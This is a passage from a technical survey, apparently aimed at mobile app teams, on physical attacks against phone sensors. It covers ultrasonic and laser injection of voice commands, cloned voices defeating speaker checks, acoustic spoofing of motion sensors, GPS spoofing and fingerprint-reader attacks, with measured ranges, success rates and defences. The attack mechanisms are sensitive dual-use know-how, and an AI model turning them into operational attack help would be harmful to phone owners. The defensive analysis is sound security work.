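| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| iPhone SE | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
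| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| LG Nexus 5X | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| Amazon Echo (smart speaker) | 165 cm | 165 cm |

Background noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise.

Song and Mittal also attacked a Nexus 5X, and succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts from 3 metres. Against an Amazon Echo, they succeeded in 40 out of 50 attempts from 2 metres. The 2017 literature therefore reports ranges of both 6 centimetres and 3 metres for the Nexus 5X. The two teams used different equipment, and the range depends on the equipment as much as on the phone, so a threat record shouldn't list "6 cm" as a property of the Nexus 5X.

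Range increases more slowly than power. In Song and Mittal's tests, about 2.6 times the power gave 1.6 times the distance. Strong signals also make the hidden command audible, because loudspeakers have a squared term of their own. Later researchers avoided this by splitting the signal among many small loudspeakers. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews one system with 61 loudspeakers that reached 7.62 metres and another with 40 that reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres. Both needed bulky equipment and mains power.

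Their own device, MetaAttack, runs on batteries and fits in a travel bag. It uses a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial, a solid part with internal channels smaller than the sound's wavelength and shaped to block or strengthen chosen frequencies. The metamaterial blocks the audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound into a narrow beam. On ten phones and two smart speakers, a command to send a message succeeded 76% of the time on average, at an average distance of 8.85 metres. Without the metamaterial, the same loudspeakers had an average range of 2.72 metres. When volunteers walked briskly with the phones in their pockets, the attack still succeeded at least half the time from 4.1 metres.

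MetaAttack does not require the attacker to stand within arm's reach or bring in a rack of equipment. The attacker still needs an imitation of the owner's voice, and the owner must not be looking at the phone. Walls, windows and curtains weaken the beam so much that Ning and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

A table doesn't block ultrasound in the same way. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent commands through table tops from an emitter hidden underneath. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command, so the team trained a speech generator to compensate in advance and to imitate the owner's voice from about five seconds of speech. On six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24, the median success rate was above 89.8% for opening the assistant and above 82.8% for carrying out a command. The rate fell with thickness, to about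 33% through a 20-millimetre wooden board, even with a stronger signal.

In both cases, the attacker has to place equipment near the victim. McKee and Noever (2023), in *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, avoid this by using sounds between 16 and 22 kHz, which many adults can't hear but ordinary loudspeakers can play. They hid commands in a YouTube video and in video calls, so the victim's own equipment played the attack. Their evidence is weaker than that of the other studies. The paper gives an overall success rate of around 60% for a broad mix of devices and scenarios, which is little help to a team concerned with one phone. But it does introduce another kind of attacker, someone far away who only has to get the victim to press play.

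### Light that the microphone registers as sound

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) injected commands with a laser whose brightness followed a recorded sound wave. To find out why this works, they opened a microphone and aimed the beam at its separate parts. Light on the microphone's chip produced an electric current, which the circuit processed as if it came from the diaphragm, the thin membrane that normally moves with sound. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that effect disappeared, but light on the diaphragm still produced a signal. They suspect the light makes the diaphragm vibrate.

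The microphone responded almost in proportion to the change in the laser's brightness. The attack therefore doesn't rely on a squared term and leaves no noticeable distortion, so a detector built to find *m*² would miss it.

Smart speakers could be controlled from the greatest distances. A beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer controlled a Google Home from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. Phones needed much more light. A laser well above the US limit for consumer pointers worked from up to 10 metres on an iPhone XR and 5 metres on a Galaxy S9 and a Pixel 2. These figures are conservative because each device had to accept four different commands three times in a row.

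The beam needs a line of sight to the small hole in front of the microphone. It passes through a closed window, which would badly weaken ultrasound, but a pocket, a case or a hand over the hole stops it. Phones also move, and Sugawara and colleagues expect attacks on mobile devices to be "particularly challenging", so most app teams can give laser injection a high difficulty rating. A phone fixed in a stand near a window, perhaps as a shop's payment terminal, deserves a separate record.

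### Recorded and cloned voices

Sugawara and colleagues found that the assistants on Apple's and Google's phones, which are meant to respond only to their owner's voice, checked the voice only for the wake word. For example, a woman could say "Hey Siri" and a man could speak the rest of the command. An attacker therefore needed just one short recording of the owner, and recordings of the enrolled voice worked in the laser tests.

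Often an attacker did not even need that recording. Sugawara and colleagues tested four phones and tablets, and each accepted at least one of 18 stock computer voices as the enrolled woman's. Zhang and colleagues had earlier passed the owner check on an iPhone 4s with 35 of 89 stock voices (39%). Both results are old, so a team should repeat the tests on current phones before relying on the figures. They still show that an owner check designed mainly for convenience may accept a wide range of voices.

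A bank's speaker recognition is usually stricter. The model turns a recording into a list of numbers, a voiceprint, and compares it with the one on file. A common measure is the cosine similarity. For voiceprints *a* and *b*, it is

*a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The app accepts the speaker if the result is above a threshold.

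*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Clones from three voice-cloning systems averaged more than 0.55, and the model often accepted clones from each system as the target speaker. The model's false acceptance rate for natural speech was 0.01%. That rate covers strangers speaking in their own voices, so a vendor can advertise it honestly even if clones defeat the product.

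Attackers don't need much speech to clone a voice. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) tested voice clones made from different amounts of participants' speech, as little as a single sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on a speaker recognition model. Different models use different scales, so 0.70 here isn't necessarily better than 0.55 in the other study.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites a finding by Hong and colleagues that clones from one system, Bert-VITS2, passed high-security speaker recognition 82.7% of the time. The survey adds that this work focused on digital tests and did little to examine how a clone changes as it passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. The figure is therefore better evidence about audio that an attacker inserts as a file than about a clone played beside a phone.

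Asking the user to say random words defeats a prepared recording, just as asking for random movements defeats a prepared video. It protects much less against a cloned voice, because voice-cloning software can produce any sentence the attacker types.

### Commands hidden in other sounds

Adversarial audio is an adversarial example for speech: a song or spoken sentence altered so that people hear nothing suspicious but the recogniser outputs a command. The attacker calculates the changes in the way already described for pictures, using sound samples instead of pixels. Playback is the difficult part, because loudspeakers and echoes change the sound, much as printing changes a pattern.

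Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, a paper about a protective cover for microphones, list the success rates of five such attacks when played aloud:

| Attack | Year | Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 2018 | 1.5 m | 82% |
| Devil's Whisper | 2020 | 2 m | 90% |
| KENKU | 2023 | 0.3 m | 70% |
| SMACK | 2023 | 0.5 m | 64.7% |
| ALIF | 2024 | 0.3 m | 85.7% |

The attacks had different targets and commands, so the table doesn't show which is best. Like GenDroid's attack on image models, KENKU and ALIF need no access to the recogniser's weights. Their short distances would suit an attack played in a video on a laptop next to the phone better than one played from a loudspeaker across a room.

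Attackers can also combine methods. The MetaAttack paper describes an earlier attack, VRIFLE, which sends ultrasound while the owner is speaking to change how the recogniser interprets a genuine command. It had a range of 1.8 metres. For a transcription app, this is more worrying than a complete hidden sentence, because the speaker expects text to appear at that moment and may not check every word.

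### Audio replaced in software

An attacker who controls the phone can use hooking to replace the microphone's recording with an audio file, without playing any sound. The app then receives audio without room echo, background noise or loudspeaker distortion, unless the attacker adds them to make it more convincing.

Replacing the microphone's audio is probably the most worrying attack on a bank's voice check, because an impostor can do it on their own phone with a clone of the victim's voice. The 82.7% bypass rate is the closest available measurement because it comes from digital tests, but it applies only to the recogniser. It doesn't include the work of getting a file into a particular app, or the chance that the app detects a modified phone. Multiplying the rate by a guess for those steps would produce a number that looks more precise than it is.

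Malicious code with enough control over a victim's phone to replace the microphone's data could often read messages or tap buttons directly, so an attacker would have little reason to fake a voice command.

### What the results mean for a locked phone

A success rate for voice assistant attacks may mean how often an attack opens the assistant, gets its words recognised or gets an action carried out. The phone's lock mainly affects the last. Sugawara and colleagues note that assistants on phones and tablets required the user to unlock the device before they carried out certain commands, such as opening a front door or switching off a home alarm.

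| Study | Newer phones in the tests | Conditions that helped the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2017 | iPhone 7 Plus | Researchers opened the assistant by hand for the command tests |
| Sugawara and colleagues, 2020 | iPhone XR | The phone had learned the same voice that spoke the commands |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Galaxy S24, Huawei Mate X6 | The owner leaves the phone active on a table; the attacker has a voice sample |
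| Ning and colleagues, 2025 (MetaAttack) | iPhone 14 Pro | The owner isn't looking; the attacker has imitated the owner's voice |

None of these success rates measures how often an attack made a locked phone send a payment or do anything else that requires unlocking. The recent studies are good evidence that false sound can still activate an assistant and start harmless-looking actions on fairly new phones. Those actions can also do harm, since a message to a colleague may be enough for a fraud and a phone call lets the attacker listen to the room.

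The MetaGuardian paper lists all its test devices, including newer phones such as the iPhone 16 Pro and Pixel 8 Pro, as compatible with three ultrasonic attacks. But the distances it quotes for those attacks match earlier studies on older devices, such as 19.8 metres for an iPhone X, so they shouldn't go into a threat record as measurements on an iPhone 16 Pro.

If an app accepts voice commands only while it is open on an unlocked phone, many of these attacks can work only while the owner is using the app and likely to notice. Commands that work from the lock screen lack that protection, so the app team should list each one separately.

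### Which defence stops which attack

Most microphone defences work against one physical effect and do nothing about the others.

| Defence | Ultrasound | Laser | Recording or clone played aloud | Adversarial audio | Audio replaced in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering ultrasound before the amplifier | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Opaque barrier at the microphone | Not by itself | Yes | No | No | No |
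| Detecting squared-term distortion | On some phones | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing several microphones | Often | Yes, unless the beam covers them all | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Speaker check | Only if the voice is wrong | Only if the voice is wrong | Recording or good clone: no | Only if the voice is wrong | Only if the voice is wrong |
| Confirmation by touch on an unlocked phone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the owner is the victim | Yes | Not if the attacker holds the phone |

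#### Filters and barriers

A filter against ultrasound has to act before the squared term recovers the hidden command. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that don't respond above 20 kHz, and point to the iPhone 6 Plus as one that resisted well. The later iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 centimetres, so buyers can't assume that a newer model is as resistant as an older one. Zhang and colleagues also propose a circuit that detects modulated ultrasound, works out the hidden command and subtracts it. A manufacturer can protect against lasers by putting a barrier in front of the diaphragm that blocks straight beams but lets sound bend round it. App teams can't make any of these changes.

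MetaGuardian is an external ultrasound filter. The phone version is a resin cover, 40 by 25 by 15 millimetres, that clips over the bottom microphone and needs no power or software. Three small cavities in the cover absorb ultrasound. Each cavity would normally work over only a narrow band, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Three are enough because they sit in a line 0.1 millimetres apart, where they affect one another and each covers a wider band. In simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through.

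A second, coiled channel amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, where attackers often hide adversarial changes. This is meant to distort those changes while leaving the main parts of speech recognisable. The opaque resin blocks lasers, and side openings let voices in.

Ning and colleagues tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers. It blocked every ultrasonic attack from the usual maximum distances and more than 93% from half a metre. It also blocked all attempts at the five adversarial attacks from their usual distances and more than 97% from 10 centimetres. The team didn't try to inject commands with lasers, but measured how much laser light passed through the cover and found none. Phones with the cover still recognised all the ordinary commands tested, both from 20 volunteers and from synthetic voices.

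If synthetic speech passes through the cover as well as a person's voice does, as in that last result, the cover will not stop a cloned voice played aloud. The ordinary commands tested were short, such as "play music", so they are a poor guide to how the cover affects dictation or speaker recognition, which may suffer more from a strong boost at 2 to 4 kHz. One passage on the measurements gives a band of only 16 to 28 kHz for what appears to be the same arrangement of cavities, so a buyer should ask for the measured band.

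The paper lists further limits. The cover works only on fixed frequency bands, so an attacker who changes frequency may get round it. It doesn't stop electromagnetic interference, and it may disable functions that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. It is also bulky and unattractive. A company could reasonably require one for a phone in a fixed, exposed place, but few customers would clip one to their own phone to use a banking app.

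Liu and colleagues' defence uses the phone's own loudspeaker, so it needs no extra hardware. The loudspeaker continuously plays an ultrasonic signal that, after passing through the same squared term, garbles any hidden command. The defence blocked more than 98% of three kinds of ultrasonic attack without disturbing normal speech. However, the attacks were not designed to overcome it, and the phone would have to play the signal whenever its microphone was on.

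#### Traces in the recording

Software can look for the traces that *m*² leaves in a recording. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly classified all 14 test recordings, only seven of which were attacks. A detector that misses a quarter of all attacks would still catch all seven about 13% of the time (0.75⁷), so the result shows little more than that the idea is feasible.

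Differences between phones are a bigger difficulty. MetaAttack tested a rebuilt version of LipRead, a well-known detector of this kind, on nine phones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on five of them, including an iPhone 13, but less than 63.3% of the time on the other four, including an iPhone 14 Pro. MetaGuardian found that one of the detector's features varied by about 81% between devices recording the same command. The two papers share authors who were promoting a different defence, but hardware differences are a plausible explanation, since *B* depends on the microphone and amplifier. A team using such a detector should set its threshold separately for each phone model.

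#### Several microphones

Ordinary sound reaches all of a phone's microphones, but a narrow laser beam reaches only one, so software that requires the signals to agree would reject the laser's command. The assistants that Sugawara and colleagues tested evidently didn't require this, because a beam on a single microphone was enough. A wider beam can cover every microphone at once, which a modified laser flashlight did from about 10 metres.

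Comparing microphones also helps against ultrasound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, which uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound does, so its level should drop more between the near microphone and the far one. An app can't make either comparison if it receives only one combined channel, so the phone maker often has to implement this control too.

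#### Speaker checks and confirmation

A speaker check is useful against an attacker who has no sample of the owner's voice. It should cover the whole command, so that an attacker can't play a recording of the owner's wake word and then give the command in another voice. Against clones, the app also needs a detector of synthetic speech. Vendors often quote such a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine speech rejected. A bank will seldom want to operate at that threshold, so it should ask for the APCER and BPCER at the threshold it would use.

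The confirmation screen suggested for the bill reader also works against false voice commands, however they were injected, provided that it waits for a touch on an unlocked phone. A spoken "yes" is much weaker, because whoever injected the command can inject the answer. The attacks in both the laser and MetaAttack studies include turning down the volume first, so the owner may not hear the question. Sugawara and colleagues suggest asking a simple random question, which helps if the attacker is too far away to hear it.

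Spoken PINs need a limit on attempts. With a smart lock that had none, Sugawara and colleagues could try one code every 13 seconds through a Google Home, and all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 36 hours. An app team can limit attempts and add a confirmation screen without help from the phone maker. However, a driver or a cook who uses voice commands to keep their hands free will not want to touch the screen each time. The team can ask for confirmation only when a false command would be expensive or hard to undo, and let the phone play music or set a timer without it.

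## Motion, location, fingerprint and touch sensors

A loudspeaker can falsify a phone's motion readings as well as its microphone recordings. The accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and the gyroscope, which measures rotation, contain tiny moving parts that sound can shake. Apps feed these sensors' readings to models that count steps, recognise activities such as cycling, detect car crashes, and identify the owner by how they walk or hold the phone.

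People who want false motion readings from their own phone can put it on a rocking machine or have software invent the readings, both of which are easier than using sound. Defenders can use invented readings too. Sikder and colleagues describe three apps from Google's store that used the motion sensors to tell a real phone from a malware scanner, and installed banking malware only if the readings suggested a real user. A scanner that supplied convincing false readings could have exposed them. The same readings could also help an emulator get past an identity app.

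Sound is mainly useful to an attacker who can't touch the phone or take control of its software.

### How sound becomes movement

An accelerometer contains a small mass on springs. When the phone speeds up, the mass lags behind, and the chip calculates the acceleration as −*kd*/*m*, where *k* is the spring stiffness, *d* is how far the mass has moved and *m* is its mass. This is correct only if nothing else has moved the mass. A gyroscope's mass vibrates constantly, and the chip measures how far rotation pushes it sideways.

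A mass on a spring has a natural frequency, at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. Sound at that frequency can shake the mass while the phone lies still. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, the 2017 study that first showed how to control accelerometers this way, describe the reading as the true acceleration *s*(*t*) plus a vibration:

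*s*(*t*) + *A* cos(2π*Ft* + *φ*).

Here *F* is the frequency of the sound, *A* the strength of its effect and *φ* its starting point in the cycle. The team confirmed the formula by shaking an accelerometer while playing a tone at it.

A vibration of several thousand cycles a second is much too fast to pass for walking or turning, but sampling can make it appear slower. Suppose the mass vibrates at 5,001 Hz and the chip takes 200 readings a second. The mass completes 5,001/200 = 25.005 vibrations between readings. The 25 whole vibrations bring it back to the same point in its cycle, so each reading records it only 0.005 of a cycle further on than the last. Over 200 readings, or one second, these steps add up to one full cycle, and the app receives a smooth 1 Hz wave.

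Engineers call this aliasing. If *F* = *nF*ₛ + *ε*, where *F*ₛ is the sampling rate and *n* is the whole number that makes *ε* as small as possible, the vibration appears at the frequency *ε*. Here, 5,001 = 25 × 200 + 1, so the vibration appears at 1 Hz. At exactly 5,000 Hz, the sensor would sample the mass at the same point every time, and the app would receive a constant false acceleration.

A filter placed before the sampling step should remove everything above half the sampling rate, in this case 100 Hz. Trippel and colleagues found that the filters in many accelerometers let some of the vibration through. Filtering the readings afterwards doesn't help, because a false movement of 1 Hz is in the same frequency range as real movements.

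The amplifier is a separate weakness. A strong vibration can exceed its range, and the amplifier then cuts off the signal's peaks. If it cuts off more on one side than the other, the signal's average is no longer zero, and this constant error passes through even a good filter.

### From bare chips to phones

Trippel and colleagues tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models by playing sound at them from a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings because of their filters, and 13 gave constant false readings because of their amplifiers. Three models showed neither effect. Both units of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can practise on another device with the same model.

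In tests, attacks that exploited weak filters could manipulate the output of digital accelerometers for only a second or two, because the chips' sampling was slightly irregular. Attacks on the amplifier had no such time limit. In one, a Samsung Galaxy S5 played a sound file through its own loudspeaker. The sound altered the phone's accelerometer readings, which made another app drive a toy car forwards and backwards.

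The team also played sound to a Fitbit One fitness tracker for about 40 minutes. The tracker counted 2,100 steps, which earned 21 points in a rewards scheme. At that rate, reaching an insurer's target of 10,000 steps would take just over three hours, so a customer who wanted to fake the steps would probably use a rocking machine instead.

The results are less worrying for crash detection. A serious car crash can produce tens of g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), while the largest false accelerations were about 2 g on the Galaxy S5 and 0.4 g on a Galaxy Note 3.

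IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* quotes McDaniel, an outside expert, who called the vulnerability cool but "not something that would keep me awake at night". The article also quotes Kevin Fu, one of the WALNUT researchers, who suggests building accelerometers that resonate at ultrasonic frequencies, which are harder to produce with ordinary loudspeakers. However, gyroscopes already resonate near or above the limit of human hearing, and researchers have attacked them with consumer loudspeakers. A higher resonant frequency may make an attack harder, but it also makes the attack inaudible to people.

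The gyroscope attacks come from *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The main obstacle was that a phone's sampling rate drifts. In the example above, if the rate rises from 200 to 200.1 readings a second, the false signal changes from 1 Hz to 5,001 − 25 × 200.1 = −1.5 Hz. The minus sign means the wave now runs through its cycle in reverse. At the higher frequencies that affect gyroscopes, *n* is larger, so the same drift changes the false signal's frequency more.

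Drift in a phone's sensor sampling rate is normal. *KITE* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recorded the sampling rates of seven volunteers' phones for two weeks. The sensors were set to 50 readings a second, but the actual rates varied within a range of 0.3.

Tu and colleagues made the sound louder while the false rotation went the way they wanted and quieter while it went the other way, rather than trying to hold the false signal steady. Alternatively, they changed the pitch slightly to reverse the signal whenever it was about to turn back. A stationary iPhone 5 registered 1,008 degrees of rotation, almost three full turns, in about 25 seconds.

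They could control the gyroscope in all six phones they tested. The middle column below gives the greatest distance at which sound produced a noticeable false rotation. The greatest distance for control was about a third to a half of that, depending on the method, and the last column gives the distances calculated from these fractions.

| Phone | Any noticeable effect | Control, estimated |
|---|---|---|
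| Huawei Honor V8 | 7.7 m | 2.6–3.9 m |
| iPhone 5 | 5.8 m | 1.9–2.9 m |
| iPhone 5S | 5.6 m | 1.9–2.8 m |
| iPhone 7 | 2.0 m | 0.7–1.0 m |
| iPhone 6S | 0.8 m | 0.3–0.4 m |
| Google Pixel | 0.4 m | 0.1–0.2 m |

A phone's age does not reliably predict its resistance, since the iPhone 7 reacted from more than twice as far away as the older iPhone 6S.

An attacker can avoid the distance problem by getting an app onto the phone. Tu and colleagues wrote one that played inaudible sound through the Honor V8's own loudspeaker, read the gyroscope without needing permission, and corrected the sound as the sampling rate drifted. The app turned the direction shown in Google Maps by 392 degrees in 32 seconds, then turned it back. It falsified only the phone's heading, so Google Maps still showed the right position.

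Without such feedback, steady control is much harder. *TPatch* (2024), a study of attacks on cars, notes that an attacker needs to follow the victim's sensor readings in real time to keep the sound synchronised, which is difficult on the road. Movement makes this harder because the distance to the loudspeaker keeps changing and real motion mixes with the false signal. Gao and colleagues compensated for drift to produce steadier false readings. But against moving devices with sensors on several axes, such as drones, they could only cause disruption from a distance, and had to attach a small sound source to the device to control the readings.

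A stranger with a loudspeaker probably could not imitate the owner's walk well enough to fool a model that identifies people by their movements, because a phone in a pocket is moving and its sensors measure several axes. None of these experiments tried this. A threat record for that feature should give more weight to recorded or invented readings supplied by software than to loudspeaker attacks.

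Disturbing a sensor from a long distance does not show that an attacker can control its readings. *GAIROSCOPE* (2022) reports that a computer's loudspeakers could affect a phone's gyroscope from up to 8 metres away. The attack used this to send data secretly to an app on the phone at 8 bits a second, which requires only that the app can detect the disturbance.

Later studies have extended these attacks to other devices. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful attacks on accelerometers in virtual and augmented reality headsets, and *Banshee* (2026) applies the method to the motorised mounts that steady drone cameras. These results are a good reason to test current phones, but the success rates don't apply to phones with different chips and cases.

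### Sound that blurs the camera's picture

Phones use motion readings to steady the camera, so a false reading can blur a picture even when the camera is still. The stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture to cancel a movement that never happened.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this blur to mislead object detectors in *Poltergeist* (2021). They fixed a Galaxy S20 inside a car, placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. For each attack, they first photographed the scene and calculated which blur would produce the error they wanted. They recorded 12 five-second videos (1,800 frames in total) and ran them through a detector.

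| Aim | Average success | Range over four scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 98.3% | 95.2–100% |
| Make the detector report an object that isn't there | 43.7% | 17.1–75.7% |
| Change one object into another | 43.1% | 15.0–81.4% |

Each percentage is a share of video frames. The 150 frames in a video show nearly the same scene under the same sound, so the evidence is closer to 12 trials than to 1,800. The false motion and the blur came from a real phone, but the detector ran on separate computers. A later journal article, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, adds two models that detect road lanes.

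Hiding an object is the easiest aim because almost any heavy blur will do. In a selfie check, the user would notice and try again. Hiding an object is more dangerous in an app that warns drivers about pedestrians, because a driver who gets no warning may assume the road is clear.

Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, found a weaker effect without a stabiliser. They used low-pitched sound to vibrate a webcam filming pictures on a monitor, and the detection rate fell by nearly 10% at the most effective pitches. They argue that low-pitched sound could work from further away than ultrasound, but they had fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the experiment did not test range.

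### Stopping false motion inside the sensor

The best place to stop these attacks is before the sampling step, with a filter that removes the vibration and an amplifier with enough range to handle it. Only chip and phone manufacturers can make these changes.

Padding also helps. Tu and colleagues cite tests in which 12 millimetres of microfibre cloth reduced the false signal in gyroscopes by 65%, and by 90% in the best case. But that much cloth is thicker than a typical phone.

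Trippel and colleagues propose two changes to the sampling. The first adds a small random delay before each reading, so that the vibration no longer turns into a slow, regular wave, and then averages several readings. The second takes two readings half a vibration apart. If the true acceleration is *s* and the vibration adds *v* to the first reading, it subtracts *v* from the second, and the average is

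((*s* + *v*) + (*s* − *v*))/2 = *s*.

Both methods greatly reduced false signals in tests on two accelerometers. Neither works if the amplifier has already turned the vibration into a constant error. They also require controlling exactly when each reading is taken, which an ordinary phone app can't do.

### Looking for false motion in the operating system

Hershkovitz and Oren's *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System* presents SDIOS, a detector that checks gyroscope readings before any app receives them. Existing apps need no changes, and by default SDIOS withholds readings it classifies as false. A developer can also adapt an app to receive a trust value with each reading and choose how the app responds. In most of the open-source apps that Hershkovitz and Oren adapted, this took fewer than 20 lines of code.

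SDIOS turns a series of readings into a picture. It first scales the readings to lie between −1 and 1. For each pair of readings *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, it then calculates one pixel:

*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − √(1 − *x*ᵢ²) √(1 − *x*ⱼ²).

The result is a 120-by-120-pixel image that shows how readings at different moments relate to one another. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it, processes this image. Hershkovitz and Oren trained it only on normal movement, from 82 people doing activities such as walking, climbing stairs, typing and playing a game. It should therefore rebuild normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The average error was about 0.02 for normal readings and 0.07 for attacks, and SDIOS raises an alarm above 0.027.

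On recorded data, SDIOS detected 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of normal samples, but it did much worse on live phones. For each phone, the paper gives the accuracy, the share of attacks detected and the share of alarms that were correct. The last column below is calculated from those three figures.

| Phone | Attacks detected | Alarms that were correct | Normal readings flagged, approximately |
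|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 3T, first | 75% | 75% | 8% |
| OnePlus 3T, second | 47% | 28% | 35% |
| LG G2 | 43% | 17% | 58% |
| OnePlus 7 Pro, first | 67% | 34% | 37% |
| OnePlus 7 Pro, second | 75% | 52% | 20% |
| Average | 61% | 41% | 32% |

Two phones of the same model gave very different results, so a separate threshold for each model might not be enough. Hershkovitz and Oren think the main cause is too little training data and too few kinds of movement. Even if they are right, the 84% figure is not suitable for a threat record for a live phone.

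False alarms are harmful because SDIOS withholds the readings it flags. If it withheld a third of normal readings, a step counter would miss steps and a fall alarm might miss a fall. An attacker could also silence the fall alarm by playing a crude sound that makes SDIOS block the gyroscope. An app for which missing data is dangerous should therefore use the trust value and warn the user when it can't rely on the sensor.

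SDIOS also uses a lot of power. Sensor-heavy apps used up to three times as much as without it, and total processor use on a OnePlus 3T rose from 30% to 80%. The delay averaged only 3 to 7 milliseconds, although it sometimes reached 20 or more on the older phone. Hershkovitz and Oren expect large savings from running the model on a graphics chip or AI accelerator.

The 61% result is for unsophisticated attacks, because Hershkovitz and Oren did not test an attacker who knows the detector. In their experiments, the phones lay still, and the sound disrupted the gyroscope without letting the attacker choose its readings. The slow, deliberate rotation that Tu and colleagues produced could look much more like normal movement. Hershkovitz and Oren also plan to publish their software and trained models, which would help other researchers but also let an attacker test attacks on an exact copy of the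 detector.

SDIOS cannot detect every false input. A rocking machine produces real motion, and hooking inside an app can replace the readings after they pass SDIOS's checks. Comparing gyroscope readings with those from other sensors could detect some of these cases.

### Location: false signals and false positions

Employers use location to check where staff clock in, banks feed it to fraud-detection models, and navigation apps use it to guide drivers. A satellite receiver measures how long each signal takes to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. It needs at least four satellites because it has to work out three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by about 300 metres.

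In signal injection, a transmitter imitates navigation satellites with slightly stronger signals, causing the phone to calculate a wrong position. The phone's software is unmodified, and other receivers nearby may also calculate wrong positions. In data injection, software gives the app a position that the receiver never calculated. An employee who wants to clock in from home would normally choose data injection, because it needs no transmitter and affects nobody else's phone. Someone who wants to misdirect a stranger's phone has more reason to use signal injection.

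In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a portable transmitter for about $220 and chose false positions that matched the shape of real roads, so the directions still made sense to the driver. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed them to the wrong destination. The simulator lacked some cues that might warn a driver on a familiar road, but the result shows why checking for sudden jumps in position isn't enough.

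| Check | False satellite signals | Position supplied by software |
|---|---|---|
| Android's marker for test positions | No | Yes, unless a modified phone or app hides it |
| Attestation of the phone and app | No | Often, if the method modifies either of them |
| Strength and timing of each satellite's signal | Often | Only if the software doesn't invent these too |
| Nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | Often | Only if the software leaves them unchanged |
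| Impossible speeds | Sudden jumps only | Sudden jumps only |

A workplace app should start with the marker and attestation, since its likely attacker is the person holding the phone. Those two checks would add little to a navigation app, which would do better to compare the satellite position with the one estimated from Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, and to tell the driver when the two disagree.

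### Fingerprint readers

On modern phones, the fingerprint image doesn't normally reach the app. The reader sends it to protected software, often in the TEE, which compares it with the stored prints and returns only the result to the app. An attacker who controls the phone could use hooking to change that result. The app team can prevent this by requiring a cryptographic signature from a key that the protected hardware unlocks only after a match, and checking the signature on a server.

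Small fingerprint readers capture only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them, which makes false matches more likely. Suppose a random print has a 0.01% chance of matching one stored image. If the phone stores 12 images of each of two fingers and allows five tries, the 120 comparisons raise the chance of a false match to about 1.2% (1 − 0.9999¹²⁰).

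An attacker can improve on chance by choosing partial prints that resemble many people's. *MasterPrint* (Roy, Memon and Ross, 2017) tested this using 12 images of each finger from a small reader. With the matching software set to a 0.1% false match rate per comparison, five chosen prints matched about 26% of users. Five random prints would have matched about 6% if the comparisons were independent. The experiment used image files and commercial matching software, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of making a physical print that a phone accepts.

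An artificial copy of an enrolled fingerprint is a more direct threat. In *Fingerprint cloning*, Cisco Talos (2020) cast false prints from 3D-printed moulds. Excluding devices that were never fooled, the prints worked about 80% of the time. The work was slow and needed a good copy of the victim's print, so the attack is a reasonable concern for someone targeted by a capable attacker, but less so for someone who has lost a phone.

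In *BrutePrint*, Chen and He (2023) attacked the connection between a phone's fingerprint reader and its processor. They opened the phone, inserted their own electronics and supplied one fingerprint image after another. Errors in how the phones counted failed attempts let them continue past the normal limit. All ten phone models they tested were vulnerable to some extent, and the full attack worked on all except the iPhones. They estimated that the attack would take about 40 minutes in the fastest case.

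Phone makers can stop this by encrypting and authenticating the data from the fingerprint reader, and by counting each attempt before the comparison begins. An app team can't do either, but it can require a passcode as well as a fingerprint for a large payment.

### False touches

A touchscreen contains a grid of electrodes. A finger changes how much electric charge they can hold, and a controller works out the finger's position from that change. A strong electromagnetic field can disturb this measurement and make the controller report a touch where there is no finger.

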